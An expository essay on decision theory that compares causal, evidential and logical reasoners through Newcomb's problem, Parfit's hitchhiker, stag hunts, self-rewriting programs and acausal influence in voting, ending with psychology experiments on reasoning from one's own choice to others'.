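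Arbital illustrates this with a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, a powerful predictor predicted whether the logical theory's procedure would lead an agent to pick up the bill, and bombed an orphanage if so. A logical reasoner therefore leaves the bill there. A causal reasoner remarks that the predictor has gone and takes the bill, thinking that anyone could have had it. The logical reasoner answers that an orphanage would have been bombed if logical reasoners took the bill, but not because a causal reasoner did.

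Even so, Arbital concedes that the bill seems to refute the general claim. A problem that looks fair to a causal reasoner can look unfair to a logical one, so the problems that are fair for logical reasoners don't include all those that are fair for causal reasoners. Arbital also grants that the tournament seems natural enough and that the causal reasoner comes out ahead in it. Unlike the bomber, nobody in the tournament singles out one theory for punishment, and the logical reasoners just happen to be numerous.

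One reader of the page questioned whether the logical reasoners lose at all. Their aim is to score points, and they score more by cooperating than they would by defecting. If their aim were to finish above the causal reasoner, the tournament would be rigged, because no fixed choice could achieve that. They trail by 101 points if they cooperate and tie if they defect. The reader also thought that a fair test should put different agents into exactly the same surroundings and compare their scores. By that standard, the causal reasoner wins, with 294 points to the logical reasoner's 196.

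This reverses the two sides' usual positions. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists say that the other side gets rich only because the situation rewards a certain kind of agent. As Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, decision theorists commonly accept that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. In one of his examples, a man would rather pay a blackmailer than have her reveal his secret. She knows this, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose them both, she would leave him alone. Schwarz doesn't conclude that exposing them both would be rational. A logical decision theorist can likewise say that the causal reasoner's 297 points don't show that causal reasoning is rational, but will then find it harder to use the million dollars in Newcomb's problem as evidence against CDT.

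## Causal reasoners who predict you

Bob does not have to share Ann's reason for cooperating if he can work out in advance what she will do. He needs no view about acausal dependence either. Newcomb's predictor could decide by CDT herself, since the story requires her to do only three things:

1. She builds a model of you from whatever she can find out, such as your past choices, your face or, if you are a program, your source code.
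2. She uses the model to predict what you will do.
3. She does whatever will have the best effects for her if the prediction is right.

Every step from when the predictor first observes you to when it fills the box is ordinary cause and effect. Your choice isn't part of this causal chain because it comes later. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the predictor's model of you as your twin inside the predictor's mind.

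How the predictor uses her prediction depends on what she wants. If she wants to be right, she will fill the box when she expects you to take only that box. If she only wants to keep her money, she will always leave it empty, even if she can predict your choice just as well.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984) gives a more natural example in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and the only other driver is a stranger. He promises her a large reward if she drives him home, but he can pay only once they arrive. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and by then paying would be. When he lies, his blushes or tone of voice always give him away. The stranger doesn't believe him, so he spends the night in the desert. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he will die there unless the driver takes him to the city, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

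The driver can be much less perceptive than that. Suppose that she would receive $1,000, that the trip costs her $200, that half of all hitchhikers pay, and that she reads a hitchhiker's intentions correctly 90% of the time. Of the people she expects to pay, 90% will do so, and of those she expects not to pay, 10% will pay after all. Her expected gain from driving someone is therefore:

- If she expects him to pay: 0.9 × $1,000 − $200 = $700
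- If she expects him not to pay: 0.1 × $1,000 − $200 = −$100

The driver gives rides only to people she expects to pay. Someone who will pay has a 90% chance of a ride, and someone who won't has a 10% chance. If a ride is worth V dollars to the hitchhiker, a payer can expect 0.9 × (V − 1,000) and a non-payer 0.1 × V, so it is better to be a payer if the ride is worth more than $1,125. The driver's financial self-interest is enough to produce the 0.8 difference between the two chances.

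Few people are as easy to read as Parfit's hitchhiker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows David Gauthier in calling players *transparent* if their intentions are completely visible, and suggests that ordinary people are at least "translucent". But being able to read people to some degree doesn't always change what a driver does. If she were right only 75% of the time, she would still expect to gain $50 by driving someone who looked unlikely to pay. She would then drive everyone, and honest hitchhikers would have no advantage.

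The driver's decision also depends on how many other hitchhikers pay. Even at 90% accuracy, she takes everyone if more than about 69% of hitchhikers pay, because enough of those who look dishonest will then pay to make the risk worthwhile. If fewer than about 3% pay, she takes nobody. A hitchhiker's honesty affects his chances of getting a ride only when the share who pay is between these limits.

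### When a prediction changes nothing

A choice can influence a causal reasoner in this way only if the reasoner's best response depends on what they predict. In the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't, because Bob does better by defecting whatever he predicts Ann will do. So even if Bob predicts Ann perfectly, the conditional difference between their choices is zero.

The *stag hunt* is different. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting stag alone. A causal reasoner should hunt stag if she thinks her partner is more than 75% likely to hunt stag too. Suppose half of her possible partners hunt stag and she predicts them with 90% accuracy. She will join those she expects to hunt stag, so a partner gets 3.6 on average from hunting stag and 3 from hunting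 hare. If she were only 70% accurate, she would always hunt hare.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) examines what happens when one player can simulate another and respond in the way that suits her best. This can help or harm either player. In Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In a guessing game, the simulator wins if she names the same number as the other player.

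| | What the predictor does | Effect on you |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects whatever you do | None |
| Stag hunt | Hunts whatever you hunt | You can hunt stag without being left alone |
| Chicken | Swerves if you drive on, and drives on if you swerve | You can make her swerve by driving on |
| Guessing game | Names your number | You lose whichever number you choose |

Kovařík and colleagues also describe two people who never start a joint business because one could predict the other's password and empty their savings account. The potential victim expects this and refuses to take part, so both would be better off if prediction were impossible.

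Predicting can also cost money. In another of their examples, Alice could entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If Bobble has programmed the system to cooperate, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If not, Bobble takes all $150,000, her savings and the profit. If Alice can't check the system, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate it, then in one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble cooperates 93% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If checking became slightly cheaper, Alice would check just as often, but Bobble would cheat less. Both players can reach this result by causal reasoning alone, because Bobble chooses the program before Alice examines it.

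Moving in turn can also help in the prisoner's dilemma, though only one of the players can be influenced. The encyclopedia takes an example from David Hume, in which one farmer's corn ripens today and his neighbour's ripens tomorrow, and each wants the other's help with the harvest. If the neighbour helps today, the first farmer has nothing more to gain by returning the favour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

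A causal reasoner who moves second has already seen what the other player did and defects anyway, so predicting that move would not have changed his mind. But a causal reasoner who moves first does better to cooperate with someone who will return the favour. With payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0, he should cooperate if the chance that the second player will reciprocate is greater than 1/99, assuming that the second player otherwise always defects. A reputation for returning favours can therefore influence a causal reasoner who has to move first, like the driver in the desert.

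### The act or the disposition?

By the time the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, the driver has already brought him to the city, so if he changes his mind there, he keeps the $1,000 and has still had the ride. She decided to drive him because of something she noticed in the desert, such as a blush, that showed how he was disposed to act. A causal decision theorist can therefore explain the ride without acausal influence. The hitchhiker's disposition caused the blush, which led the driver to predict what he would do and then decide to drive him, and the same disposition later leads him to pay or not to pay.

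*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) represents Newcomb's problem in a similar way, with separate nodes for the agent's disposition, the agent's action and the prediction. As in the mechanised graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, CDT cuts the link between the action and the cause it shares with the prediction. But a causal reasoner can accept the whole diagram and still say that only the disposition affects the predictor.

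Parfit agrees that the harm comes from the hitchhiker's disposition, not from anything he does. According to the theory that each person should do what is best for himself, the hitchhiker should therefore become trustworthy if he can, even though keeping his promise will be irrational. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory. If a doctor advises a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient refuses and dies, the advice was still good.

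Parfit argues that the hitchhiker can't simply decide, there in the desert, to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. As long as he knows that he never acts against his own interests, he knows that he will keep the money. He could honestly decide to pay only if he were already a different sort of person.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this separates the act from the disposition too sharply. They argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to paying, it is also rational to behave predictably as if you had. Some causal decision theorists reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that only the commitment is rational. EDT doesn't help the hitchhiker either. Once he is in the city, he knows the driver rescued him, so paying is no longer evidence that she did. An agent following functional decision theory pays anyway, because it considers what its procedure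 should output in the situation the driver was predicting.

That reasoning fits some drivers better than others. A driver who imagines how the hitchhiker will think at the cash machine is running a rough version of his decision procedure. A driver who only knows that people who blush tend not to pay is relying on a symptom, as a doctor might infer a lesion from a love of smoking. Both might be right 90% of the time, and a causal reasoner who wants a ride has the same reason to become trustworthy in either case. But it is less clear that the second driver's guess depends on the hitchhiker's decision procedure in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares require.

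CDT can sometimes count the act itself as a cause. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor simulates you in such detail that you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes her to put in the million. This possibility is the starting point for Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If s is the probability that you are the simulation, and you care about what the real chooser gets, taking one box is better by:

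s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

With even odds, the advantage is $499,500. It is positive whenever s is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a causal reasoner's suspicion that she is in a simulation can be slight and still make the advantage positive.

A driver who glances at a hitchhiker's face does not simulate him in such detail. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps still identify with a prediction that is sure to match what she does, as if she might be an entity in the predictor's mind. They prove that if she has suitable beliefs of this kind, and the other party's behaviour varies smoothly enough with her policy, CDT permits the policy that would have looked best beforehand. Even then, she is either the real chooser or the simulated one and affects only what that one can cause, whereas on the logical theories she controls both the prediction and the real choice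 at once.

### The agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m.

Causal reasoners who benefit from having a different disposition have a reason to give themselves one. In his exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky imagined a program that decides by CDT, can rewrite its own code at 7 a.m., and expects to face Newcomb's problem later that day. If the predictor will read the code after 7, a rewrite that makes the program take one box will cause her to put in the million. If she read the code at 6:59, the rewrite can't affect what is in the box, and a program that takes both boxes will get $1,000 more than one that takes only one.

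The program therefore rewrites itself to take one box only when the prediction relies on information from after 7. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the new program this way, and says the moment of its creation has "magical significance" for it. One participant in an online discussion saw no causal motive for treating earlier predictions differently, but the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes is one. Cooper and colleagues note that if the prediction were based on a person's DNA at birth, CDT would recommend taking both boxes at any later time, since nothing the person could do would change the prediction.

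*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies the same point to copies. Suppose a program is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, in which each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Under CDT, the program should rewrite itself to cooperate before the copy is made, since the copy will inherit the change. A minute after the copying, CDT implies that each program should leave itself unchanged, because rewriting one no longer causes any change in the other, even though the two programs are just as similar as before and each has the same goal.

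They also show how someone could exploit this. A researcher has stolen a wealthy program's original code and is considering releasing a virus that would cost him and the program $150 million each. The program could stop the virus only by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident the program will pay. The program knows all this and can rewrite itself after the theft but before he decides.

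The researcher needs only causal reasoning, and his best response depends on what he predicts. If he foresees that the program will rewrite itself so that it can't pay, he will leave it alone. But he bases his prediction on the old code, so the program treats the prediction as beyond its influence. It calculates that if he releases the virus, paying $100 million will be better than losing $150 million, so it keeps its ability to pay. He predicts this, releases the virus and collects the money. According to Soares and Fallenstein, such a program might even pay up to $49 million to stop someone from installing a patch that would make it refuse.

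Rewriting also does little for two causal reasoners who are merely alike. Any similarity from their construction or upbringing dates from before 7 a.m., so the new programs ignore it. As Dai pointed out, a rewrite can get a stranger to cooperate only if the stranger has trustworthy evidence of it.

### Computations that pay you no attention

The driver, the blackmailer and Newcomb's predictor all study the particular agent they respond to. *Lucky Omega Problem* considers a prediction that is correct even though nobody was trying to predict this agent. Such an accidental prediction might still matter to the agent's decision, or it might matter only if the prediction and the behaviour come from some common source. The difference would matter when strangers happen to guess correctly what someone like you would do.

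Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, thinks choosing an act is a poor way to influence computations that aren't already modeling you in particular. He proposes finding a third procedure that the other party might consult and letting it guide your acts too. If the procedure's verdicts depend on how people will carry them out, your willingness to follow it can affect what it recommends to both of you. Nesov compares it to an adjudicator, or a contract between the two parties.

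For example, two traders who can't communicate might each work through the same arbitration procedure. One, Clara, already follows its verdicts. The other, Alan, adopts a policy of sending his goods if the verdict is that both should send, and keeping them otherwise. Because of this policy, the procedure can count Alan's delivery as a result of that verdict when comparing it with the alternatives. If this makes it the best verdict, Clara sends her goods too, although she has never thought about Alan. The traders don't need to resemble each other, and the procedure can be far simpler than either of them, which makes its verdict easier to predict than a stranger's behavior.

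Nesov thinks this arrangement also avoids a problem with relying on direct correlation. If Alan worked out what Clara was going to do, that knowledge would screen off any correlation between their choices. But the arrangement depends on what the procedure takes into account about Alan and Clara in reaching a verdict, so Nesov thinks Alan can learn her decision without losing his influence.

Clara must still have some reason to follow the procedure. If the trade is a single prisoner's dilemma and she decides by CDT, she will keep her goods whatever the verdict. If it is a stag hunt, she has a causal reason to follow a verdict to send them, as long as she expects her partner to follow it too.

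## Shared reasons and influence that nobody intends

Alan deliberately adopts the arbitration procedure that Clara already follows, but most people who decide in the same way never set out to do so. On a wet election day, thousands of people weigh a walk in the rain against their wish to vote. Many of them weigh it in much the same way, though they aren't predicting one another and few have heard of decision theory. If their choices are correlated, something they have in common must be producing them.

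### What two people have to share

Soares argues that, for most decisions, two people's choices can match even if they share far less than exact copies do. A stranger would need your whole mind to scream and wave their arms exactly when you do. But if the stranger runs the same decision procedure as you, which is much smaller than a mind, you both have reason to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron, who has no idea what you would draw if someone handed you a pencil but can easily tell whether you would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

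Decisions vary in how much they depend on the personal details of whoever makes them. Soares settled his view of Newcomb's problem long ago, so little about him affects his answer. Someone who is still torn between two theories draws on their own temperament and on whatever argument they heard last, so fewer people share their decision procedure. Soares adds that people can keep personal details out of a decision by first reducing it to a simple abstract problem.

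Two people's choices can be correlated even if they hold different theories of choice. A causal reasoner and an acausal reasoner who add up the same restaurant bill will get the same total. Sharing a theory doesn't guarantee correlation. One participant in an online discussion accepted superrationality completely but said they would still defect against the person they were writing to, because they didn't believe that their two choices were correlated. The other person answered that "superrational cooperator" might be a clearer name for the people in question, but that name defines the group by what its members do, so it can't explain why they would all do it.

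A single shared step can be enough, as another of Soares's examples suggests. You use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331, and you place a bet on the result. Later, Soares uses a different calculator to find out whether 1,331 is prime, and one step is to check whether 7 divides it. He thinks it would be odd to say that his calculation was responsible for your bet, even though the two calculations share a step.

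Two choices vary together only if they share a step that decides both, and in this example the shared check on 7 decides only your bet. In fact, 7 doesn't divide 1,331. If the check had, impossibly, come out the other way, your bet would have been different, but Soares would still have concluded that 1,331 isn't prime, because 11 divides it.

The number of steps people have to agree on greatly affects how likely their choices are to be linked. Suppose two people's decisions each involve fifty steps, they agree on each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and their choices are linked only if they agree on all fifty. The chance of this is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is below the threshold of 1/99 for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0. If they have to agree on only one step, the chance is 90%.

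Nobody knows which of these pictures is closer to the truth for ordinary people. A LessWrong user developing his own decision theory told Soares that an AI system should certainly cooperate if it found that its opponent happened to have identical source code. But he guessed that the link between any two humans alive today is negligible. He had seen no argument about how quickly the link weakens as two agents become less alike, and he asked whether anyone had worked out how to weigh it. Soares replied that nobody had and called this "the open part of the problem". There is no good formal account of what a change in one procedure's output implies for a similar but different procedure. In one version of updateless decision theory, the agent searches for mathematical proofs of what would follow from each act, but Soares said that this version has many problems of its own.

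### Voting in the rain

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* calls voting perhaps the most realistic problem of this kind, since a large electorate probably includes some people similar to you. How many people's choices correlate with yours, and which side those people are on, depends on what you are deciding.

Suppose you decide that rain is not a good enough reason to stay at home instead of voting. A commenter on *Politics as Charity* argued that many people make this same decision, whichever candidate they support. As in Jane's case, it also matters which side those people are on.

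Let k be the number of other people who move with you, and s the share of them on your side. Your side gains ks votes from them and the other side gains k(1 − s), so the net gain is:

ks − k(1 − s) = k(2s − 1)

If k is 2,000 and s is 0.5, the net gain is zero. If s is 0.55, your side gains 200 votes on top of your own, and if s is 0.45, it loses 200. Shulman does the same calculation for a campaign that brings out 1,000 voters, 250 of whom support the other candidate. The campaign gains a net 500 votes, half of what it would gain if all 1,000 supported its candidate.

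If you don't know which side the rain favours, you might think s is as likely to be 0.45 as 0.55. The expected gain is then zero, even though your choice is correlated with a difference of 200 votes in one direction or the other. One commenter distinguished this from the claim that the two sides balance exactly, which is very specific and needs evidence.

There are some reasons to expect s to be above one half. A Democrat is probably more like other Democrats than like Republicans. "Bad weather" may also stand for a question such as whether a particular candidate inspires you enough to get wet, which mostly that candidate's supporters will ask. Shulman points out that age, ethnicity and living in a city or the country predict well how people vote, so a storm over one city may affect mainly one party's supporters.

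Other reasons for not voting affect the two sides less equally than rain does. A Californian felt guilty when Proposition 19, a measure to legalise marijuana, failed in 2010. The Californian had been too disorganised to register in time and suspected that many other supporters had missed the deadline for the same reason. If 2,000 people did so and 80% of them supported the measure, it lost a net 1,200 votes.

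It also matters where the linked voters live. Shulman cites an estimate that a vote in New Hampshire is about a hundred times as likely to decide a presidential election as a vote in California. A net gain of 200 votes in California is therefore worth about as much as two votes in New Hampshire.

Another commenter objected that people who turn out when you do also give up their time, which is worth as much to them as yours is to you, so the time spent multiplies along with the votes. The objection makes no difference to Jane, who counts only her own money and her own hour.

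For someone who counts everybody's time equally, the link can make voting look worse. If you vote alone, one trip to the polling station gains your side one vote. If 2,000 people go with you and all vote for your side, 2,001 trips gain 2,001 votes, which is still one vote per trip. If only 55% of them vote for your side, the 2,001 trips gain a net 201 votes, or about a tenth of a vote per trip.

If everyone's decisions were linked and everyone knew it, they could save most of this effort. Another commenter suggested that each person might then vote with some small probability. If 52% of a million voters support one candidate and each person votes with a probability of 5%, about 26,000 people will vote for the favourite and 24,000 for the rival. The lead of 2,000 is roughly nine times the standard deviation, so the favourite is almost certain to win, with a twentieth of the usual effort. The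 commenter could not derive this policy from the theory and had little idea how to apply such reasoning to real people. The commenter's own decision to vote might raise the expected total by only about one vote, in which case the ordinary causal estimate would be nearly right.

### Which description of the act counts

The size of k depends on how you describe what you did. Suppose Ruth lives in a town of 100,000 potential voters, where 40,000 always vote and 30,000 never do. The other 30,000 consider the rain when deciding whether to vote. Everyone can see how hard it is raining, but nobody knows whether 70% or 50% of this last group will decide to go, and the two are equally likely.

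If Ruth knows that she is one of the people who weigh the rain, her voting raises the probability of the higher turnout from 0.5 to about 0.58, and her staying home lowers it to about 0.38. The others who weigh the rain are about 4 percentage points more likely to vote given that she votes than given that she stays home, a difference of 1,250 expected voters.

If she knew only that she had voted, she might be someone who always votes, so she could infer less from her vote. The difference would be about 370 people.

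Suppose instead that the rain had persuaded her to stay at home, but she then read an argument about acausal influence that convinced her to vote. Her choice may be evidence about other people who are considering the same argument, but not about how people weigh the rain. If forty others in town are considering the argument, and each is 50 percentage points more likely to vote given that it convinces her, then her choice is evidence of an expected twenty extra votes.

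| What Ruth knows about her act | Extra voters, given that she votes |
|---|---|
| "I voted" | About 370 |
| "I voted despite the rain" | 1,250 |
| "I voted because of a theory" | 20 |

All three descriptions are true of Ruth if she read the argument, but she can't choose whichever gives the largest number, because an evidential reasoner has to use everything she knows. If she knows that the argument changed her mind, that knowledge screens off the link with people who were only weighing the rain, so twenty is the right figure.

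If Ruth used everything she knows, including that she had toast for breakfast and read the argument on a Tuesday, she would be the only person who fitted the description, and she would have no record of similar people to go by. She has to leave out details that make no difference to how others are likely to act, and to do that she needs some idea of what produces their choices.

The logical theories offer a more direct test. Ruth can ask what would have had to come out differently for her to stay at home, and then look for other people whose choices depend on the same thing. The argument was the deciding step if she would have stayed at home without it, but not if she would have voted anyway, however much she thought about it on the way to the polling station. The test is only as reliable as her knowledge of her own reasons, and people are often unsure which of several reasons moved them.

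*The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* explains why its writer used to abstain and now votes, but the writer might not have noticed how unusual both reasons were. The writer had abstained partly in the belief that no private citizen knows enough to decide who should govern. When friends objected that democracy would collapse if everyone thought that way, the writer answered that almost nobody did. Few people stay at home for that reason, so the answer was fair as far as other voters in Sweden were concerned. But the new reason for voting, which came from thinking about Newcomb's problem, is also rare. The decision of somebody who merely puts up with the rain to vote is probably correlated with the decisions of far more of their fellow citizens.

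Voters can seldom tell from election results whether they guessed correctly who was deciding in the same way as them. One voter in New Zealand estimated that more than 30% of the potential supporters of a small party called TOP were doing so. The voter expected TOP to do worse than at the previous election, and so decided not to vote for it. TOP got about half as many votes as before, which the voter took as a sign of having reasoned well. But the party might just have become less popular, in which case its vote would have fallen even if nobody else had reasoned like this voter.

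### Does influence have to be intended?

Ruth's neighbour Tom also decides to vote despite the rain. He is a causal reasoner, and he goes because he enjoys voting and has a good coat. If Ruth's weighing of the rain is evidence about Tom's, the reverse is also true. If they are equally likely to vote, the conditional difference is the same in both directions, so any acausal influence Ruth has over Tom, he also has over her, although he would deny it.

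Defenders of acausal influence count this as influence even though Tom isn't trying to affect anyone. For them, the test is whether the other person would have acted differently if Tom had, and Tom's aims don't affect that. Ordinary causal influence needs no intention either. A man who yawns on a train may set off other yawns without noticing.

The others don't have to be thinking about Tom either. One commenter on voting argued that a single vote can't affect others even acausally, because nobody decides to vote only if some particular stranger does. Someone replied that people only need to decide for the same reasons, and that these reasons can be simple enough to lead many people to the same decision.

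Trying to influence people can even weaken the link between one's choice and theirs. In the example above, Ruth's choice is linked to those of 1,250 others if she just weighs the rain, but to those of only twenty if she votes in order to influence people. She would keep the larger number only if weighing the rain still determined her vote, for instance if following the theory meant weighing it as she would have anyway. But then the theory would not change what she did.

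A correlation this large is not necessarily influence. *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting* describes a political counterpart to *Newcomb's Problem*, in which the election forecaster Nate Silver has picked you, out of some 320 million Americans, as the perfect "bellwether voter". Your turnout matches the election result 99% of the time. This figure is part of the story, but a real forecaster could easily find people with impressive records that were due to chance. If each person's turnout matched the result at random half the time, about 312,500 out of 320 million people would have a perfect record over ten elections, and their turnout in the next election would not help predict its result.

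Even a reliable correlation might come from the wrong source, as in the smoking lesion case. Perhaps turnout among the people in Ruth's town who weigh the rain depends on whether a cold is going round and making them tired. Ruth's staying at home would then be just as good evidence that others will too, and the figure would still be 1,250. But if she had made herself go, the others would have been just as tired.

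An evidential reasoner who knew nothing more might count the 1,250 votes in both versions. A follower of the logical theories would count them only if the uncertainty is about which conclusion a shared way of weighing the rain leads to, because Ruth's decision settles that. A causal reasoner would not count them in either version.

Even in the favourable version, Soares would say that the shared way of weighing the rain controls Tom, and that Ruth does not. When Carlsmith asked whether a person at least controls the output of their own algorithm, Soares answered that "the algorithm controls the output of me". He can't make his decision theory recommend taking both boxes. He grants that it is sometimes useful to say that a person determines their algorithm's output, especially if they are still working out how to decide.

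### Rocks painted "vote"

Tom and Ruth at least weigh considerations, but one LessWrong commenter doubted that many people do. The commenter claimed that hardly anyone justifies voting by formal reasoning. Some people vote because they think of themselves as voters, some think voting is pointless, and others scarcely notice the election. The commenter compared them to rocks, some painted with "Vote", some with "Don't vote", and the rest scattered in a field, taking no part.

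The commenter nevertheless thought that such rocks coordinate. If two rocks with the same word on them coordinate, then so do people with fixed habits, people who follow simple rules, people whose rules take other people's rules into account, and, at the most complex end, AI systems that reason about one another in detail. The simpler ones have to be more alike to coordinate.

Another participant replied that two ants in an anthill are merely similar physical systems. In this participant's view, acausal coordination requires someone to consider accurately what would be different if they chose otherwise, and requires this to affect their choice. The participant saw this as a yes-or-no matter. The first commenter asked whether choosing between two restaurants by imagining an evening at each would count. It would meet the condition as stated, but nobody would call it coordination with anyone.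 The condition should therefore require the person to consider what *other people* would do if that person chose differently. That would exclude Tom and nearly everybody else who takes the rain into account.

The two of them may be asking different questions. One is whether people are *coordinating*, which plausibly depends on what they have in mind. The other is whether one person's choice bears on another's, which depends on what produces the two choices. The rocks differ from Tom in this respect, because nothing that happens on election day determines which word is on a rock. If somebody painted a thousand rocks from one stencil, the choice of stencil made them match.

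The same goes for people with settled habits. The commenter noted that something must have made them voters or non-voters in the first place. If a young woman is deciding whether to become a regular voter, her decision may depend on the same considerations as those of others her age, and a link between their decisions could affect elections for decades. By the time she is sixty and votes without thinking, that decision is long past. In Ruth's town, the 70,000 people with fixed habits add nothing to k, so the objection greatly reduces the number of people Ruth could influence, though not to zero, because 30,000 are still making up their minds.

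A related objection is that people who say "what if everyone stayed at home?" are not motivated by that thought. One LessWrong writer presented voting as everyday acausal coordination but admitted that the same argument would support paying extra tax voluntarily. Almost nobody does that, not even people who want their own taxes to go up. The writer argued that because so few people pay extra, nobody's choice to do so is linked with many others. A critic offered the simpler explanation that voting is normal, unlike paying extra tax. On this account, people vote for social and emotional reasons and would do so whatever the argument implied.

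The critic's explanation fits the tax case at least as well, and it assumes less about voters. But it only shows that the argument is not the deciding step for most people. Their sense of what is normal could still be a deciding step, if they are unsure whether it is strong enough to get them to vote in the rain.

### Drescher and Yudkowsky on people who don't know the theory

When the LessWrong reader asked whether keeping off the grass could influence neighbours who had never heard of these theories, one commenter replied that Drescher seems to think it could, but that Yudkowsky was probably more sceptical.

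Near the end of *Good and Real*, Drescher tries to derive morality from the kind of reasoning that favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He argues that this reasoning supports Hofstadter's superrationality, and that superrationality extends to moral conduct in general. His account therefore depends heavily on whom superrational cooperation covers. If it covered only people who accept the theory, it would give nobody a reason to be kind to small children or to the many philosophers who take both boxes.

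He is optimistic because people already respond to acausal considerations without having a theory of them. He grants that this makes their behaviour somewhat fragile, because people who can't explain why they cooperate can be swayed by "seemingly sound counterarguments" such as the dominance argument. Soares similarly sees honour as a rough human substitute for the correct reasoning. Someone who pays the driver in Parfit's desert because they promised to is doing what the logical theories recommend.

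But people can do what a theory recommends without sharing a deciding step with its followers. An honourable hitchhiker may pay out of a habit his parents taught him, and would keep paying whatever a decision theorist concluded about the case. Drescher's view is most plausible for neighbours who stop at the edge of the lawn, ask themselves what would happen if everyone crossed, and would cross if the answer were "nothing much". They are weighing nearly the same question as the resident, in plainer words. Experiments on voters give some idea of how often such thoughts change what people do.

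Yudkowsky's doubt is harder to assess, because the commenter who reported it didn't give Yudkowsky's reasons. In his own remarks on the book, Yudkowsky made a broader complaint. After talking with Drescher at length, he thought Drescher was trying to get far too much "ought" out of timeless decision theory, to the point of believing that it yields morality itself. His doubt about the neighbours would also fit what he told Dai, that a follower of the theory should defect against anyone whose choice doesn't depend on the follower's own.

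One of Yudkowsky's suggestions nevertheless helps Drescher. Dai thought that Drescher's book overlooked an important difference between Newcomb's problem and a single prisoner's dilemma, and that this was fatal to its argument. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ, but proposed that a player's decision to spend effort looking for a way to defect could count as defecting, either outright or with some probability. The deciding step would then come before the choice between cooperating and defecting. People who have never heard of decision theory also take this step when they wonder whether they might cut across the grass just this once. The resident could share it with them, but only if the resident hasn't read about acausal influence and replaced the step with a calculation that none of the neighbours would make.

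## What experiments show about reasoning from your own choice to others'

Many people who have never heard of acausal influence act as if their own choice were a sign of what others will do. Most experiments on this measure belief. For example, they can show whether a voter like Ruth expects more of her fellow supporters to vote if she does, but they don't test whether those supporters' choices depend on hers.

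### The voter's illusion

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under the first theory, a student could see her own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too, and so that her side would win. Under the second, her vote was not a sign of the result. One vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but students who read the first theory were more likely to say they would vote.

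A causal reasoner would have given the same answer either way, so some of the students were not thinking about their votes in purely causal terms. They may have thought of voting as a way of getting other people to vote, or only as a good sign that they would. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test whether anyone else's turnout varied with the students' choices.

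In the paper's other experiment, which didn't involve predicting other people, thirty-eight students held a forearm in cold water, exercised, and then held it in cold water again. Some were told that people who can stand the cold for longer after exercise tend to live longer, and others were told the opposite. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of a long life.

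This experiment resembles the smoking lesion problem. Keeping an arm in cold water does not lengthen anyone's life, and a person's life expectancy does not depend on their decision procedure. If people pursue good signs even here, their willingness to vote because they see it as a good sign is poor evidence that other voters' choices depend on theirs.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explain such behaviour by distinguishing observation from intervention. A student who notices that she can bear the cold water for longer may have learned something about her health. If she keeps her arm in the water to get a good result, she has intervened, and she learns much less from the result. They suggest that people deceive themselves by intervening and then treating what they did as an observation. They proposed that this requires some vagueness about which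 it was, and tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. Voters can easily be vague in this way, because they seldom know exactly why they voted.

People may also vote because they overestimate what one vote can do. The psychologists Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger (2004) separated this motive, which they called a belief in personal relevance, from the expectation that like-minded people will act as you do. Someone who votes only because she exaggerates her chance of deciding the election is still reasoning causally. High turnout therefore doesn't show that many voters reason acausally.

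### Your own choice as a sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that expecting others to choose as you do can be sound statistics, although psychologists have often treated it as a mistake, which they call the false consensus effect. Suppose you don't know what share of people cooperate in some game, and consider every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Seeing one person cooperate should raise your estimate of the share from 1/2 to 2/3, and seeing one person defect should lower it to 1/3. Your own choice counts as one such observation, because you are a person too.

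The conditional difference is then 1/3, far above the threshold of 1/99 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 99, 1, 100 and 0. But by this argument a stranger's choice would tell you just as much as your own, and each observation matters less as you collect more of them. If you have already seen k people cooperate out of n, your estimate becomes (k + 2)/(n + 3) if you cooperate and (k + 1)/(n + 3) if you defect, so:

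p − q = 1/(n + 3)

After you have seen 96 other people choose, the difference is exactly 1/99. After 97, the evidential formula favours defecting, even though you are still just as similar to the other players. Your knowledge of how people usually choose has screened off most of the correlation between your choice and the next player's.

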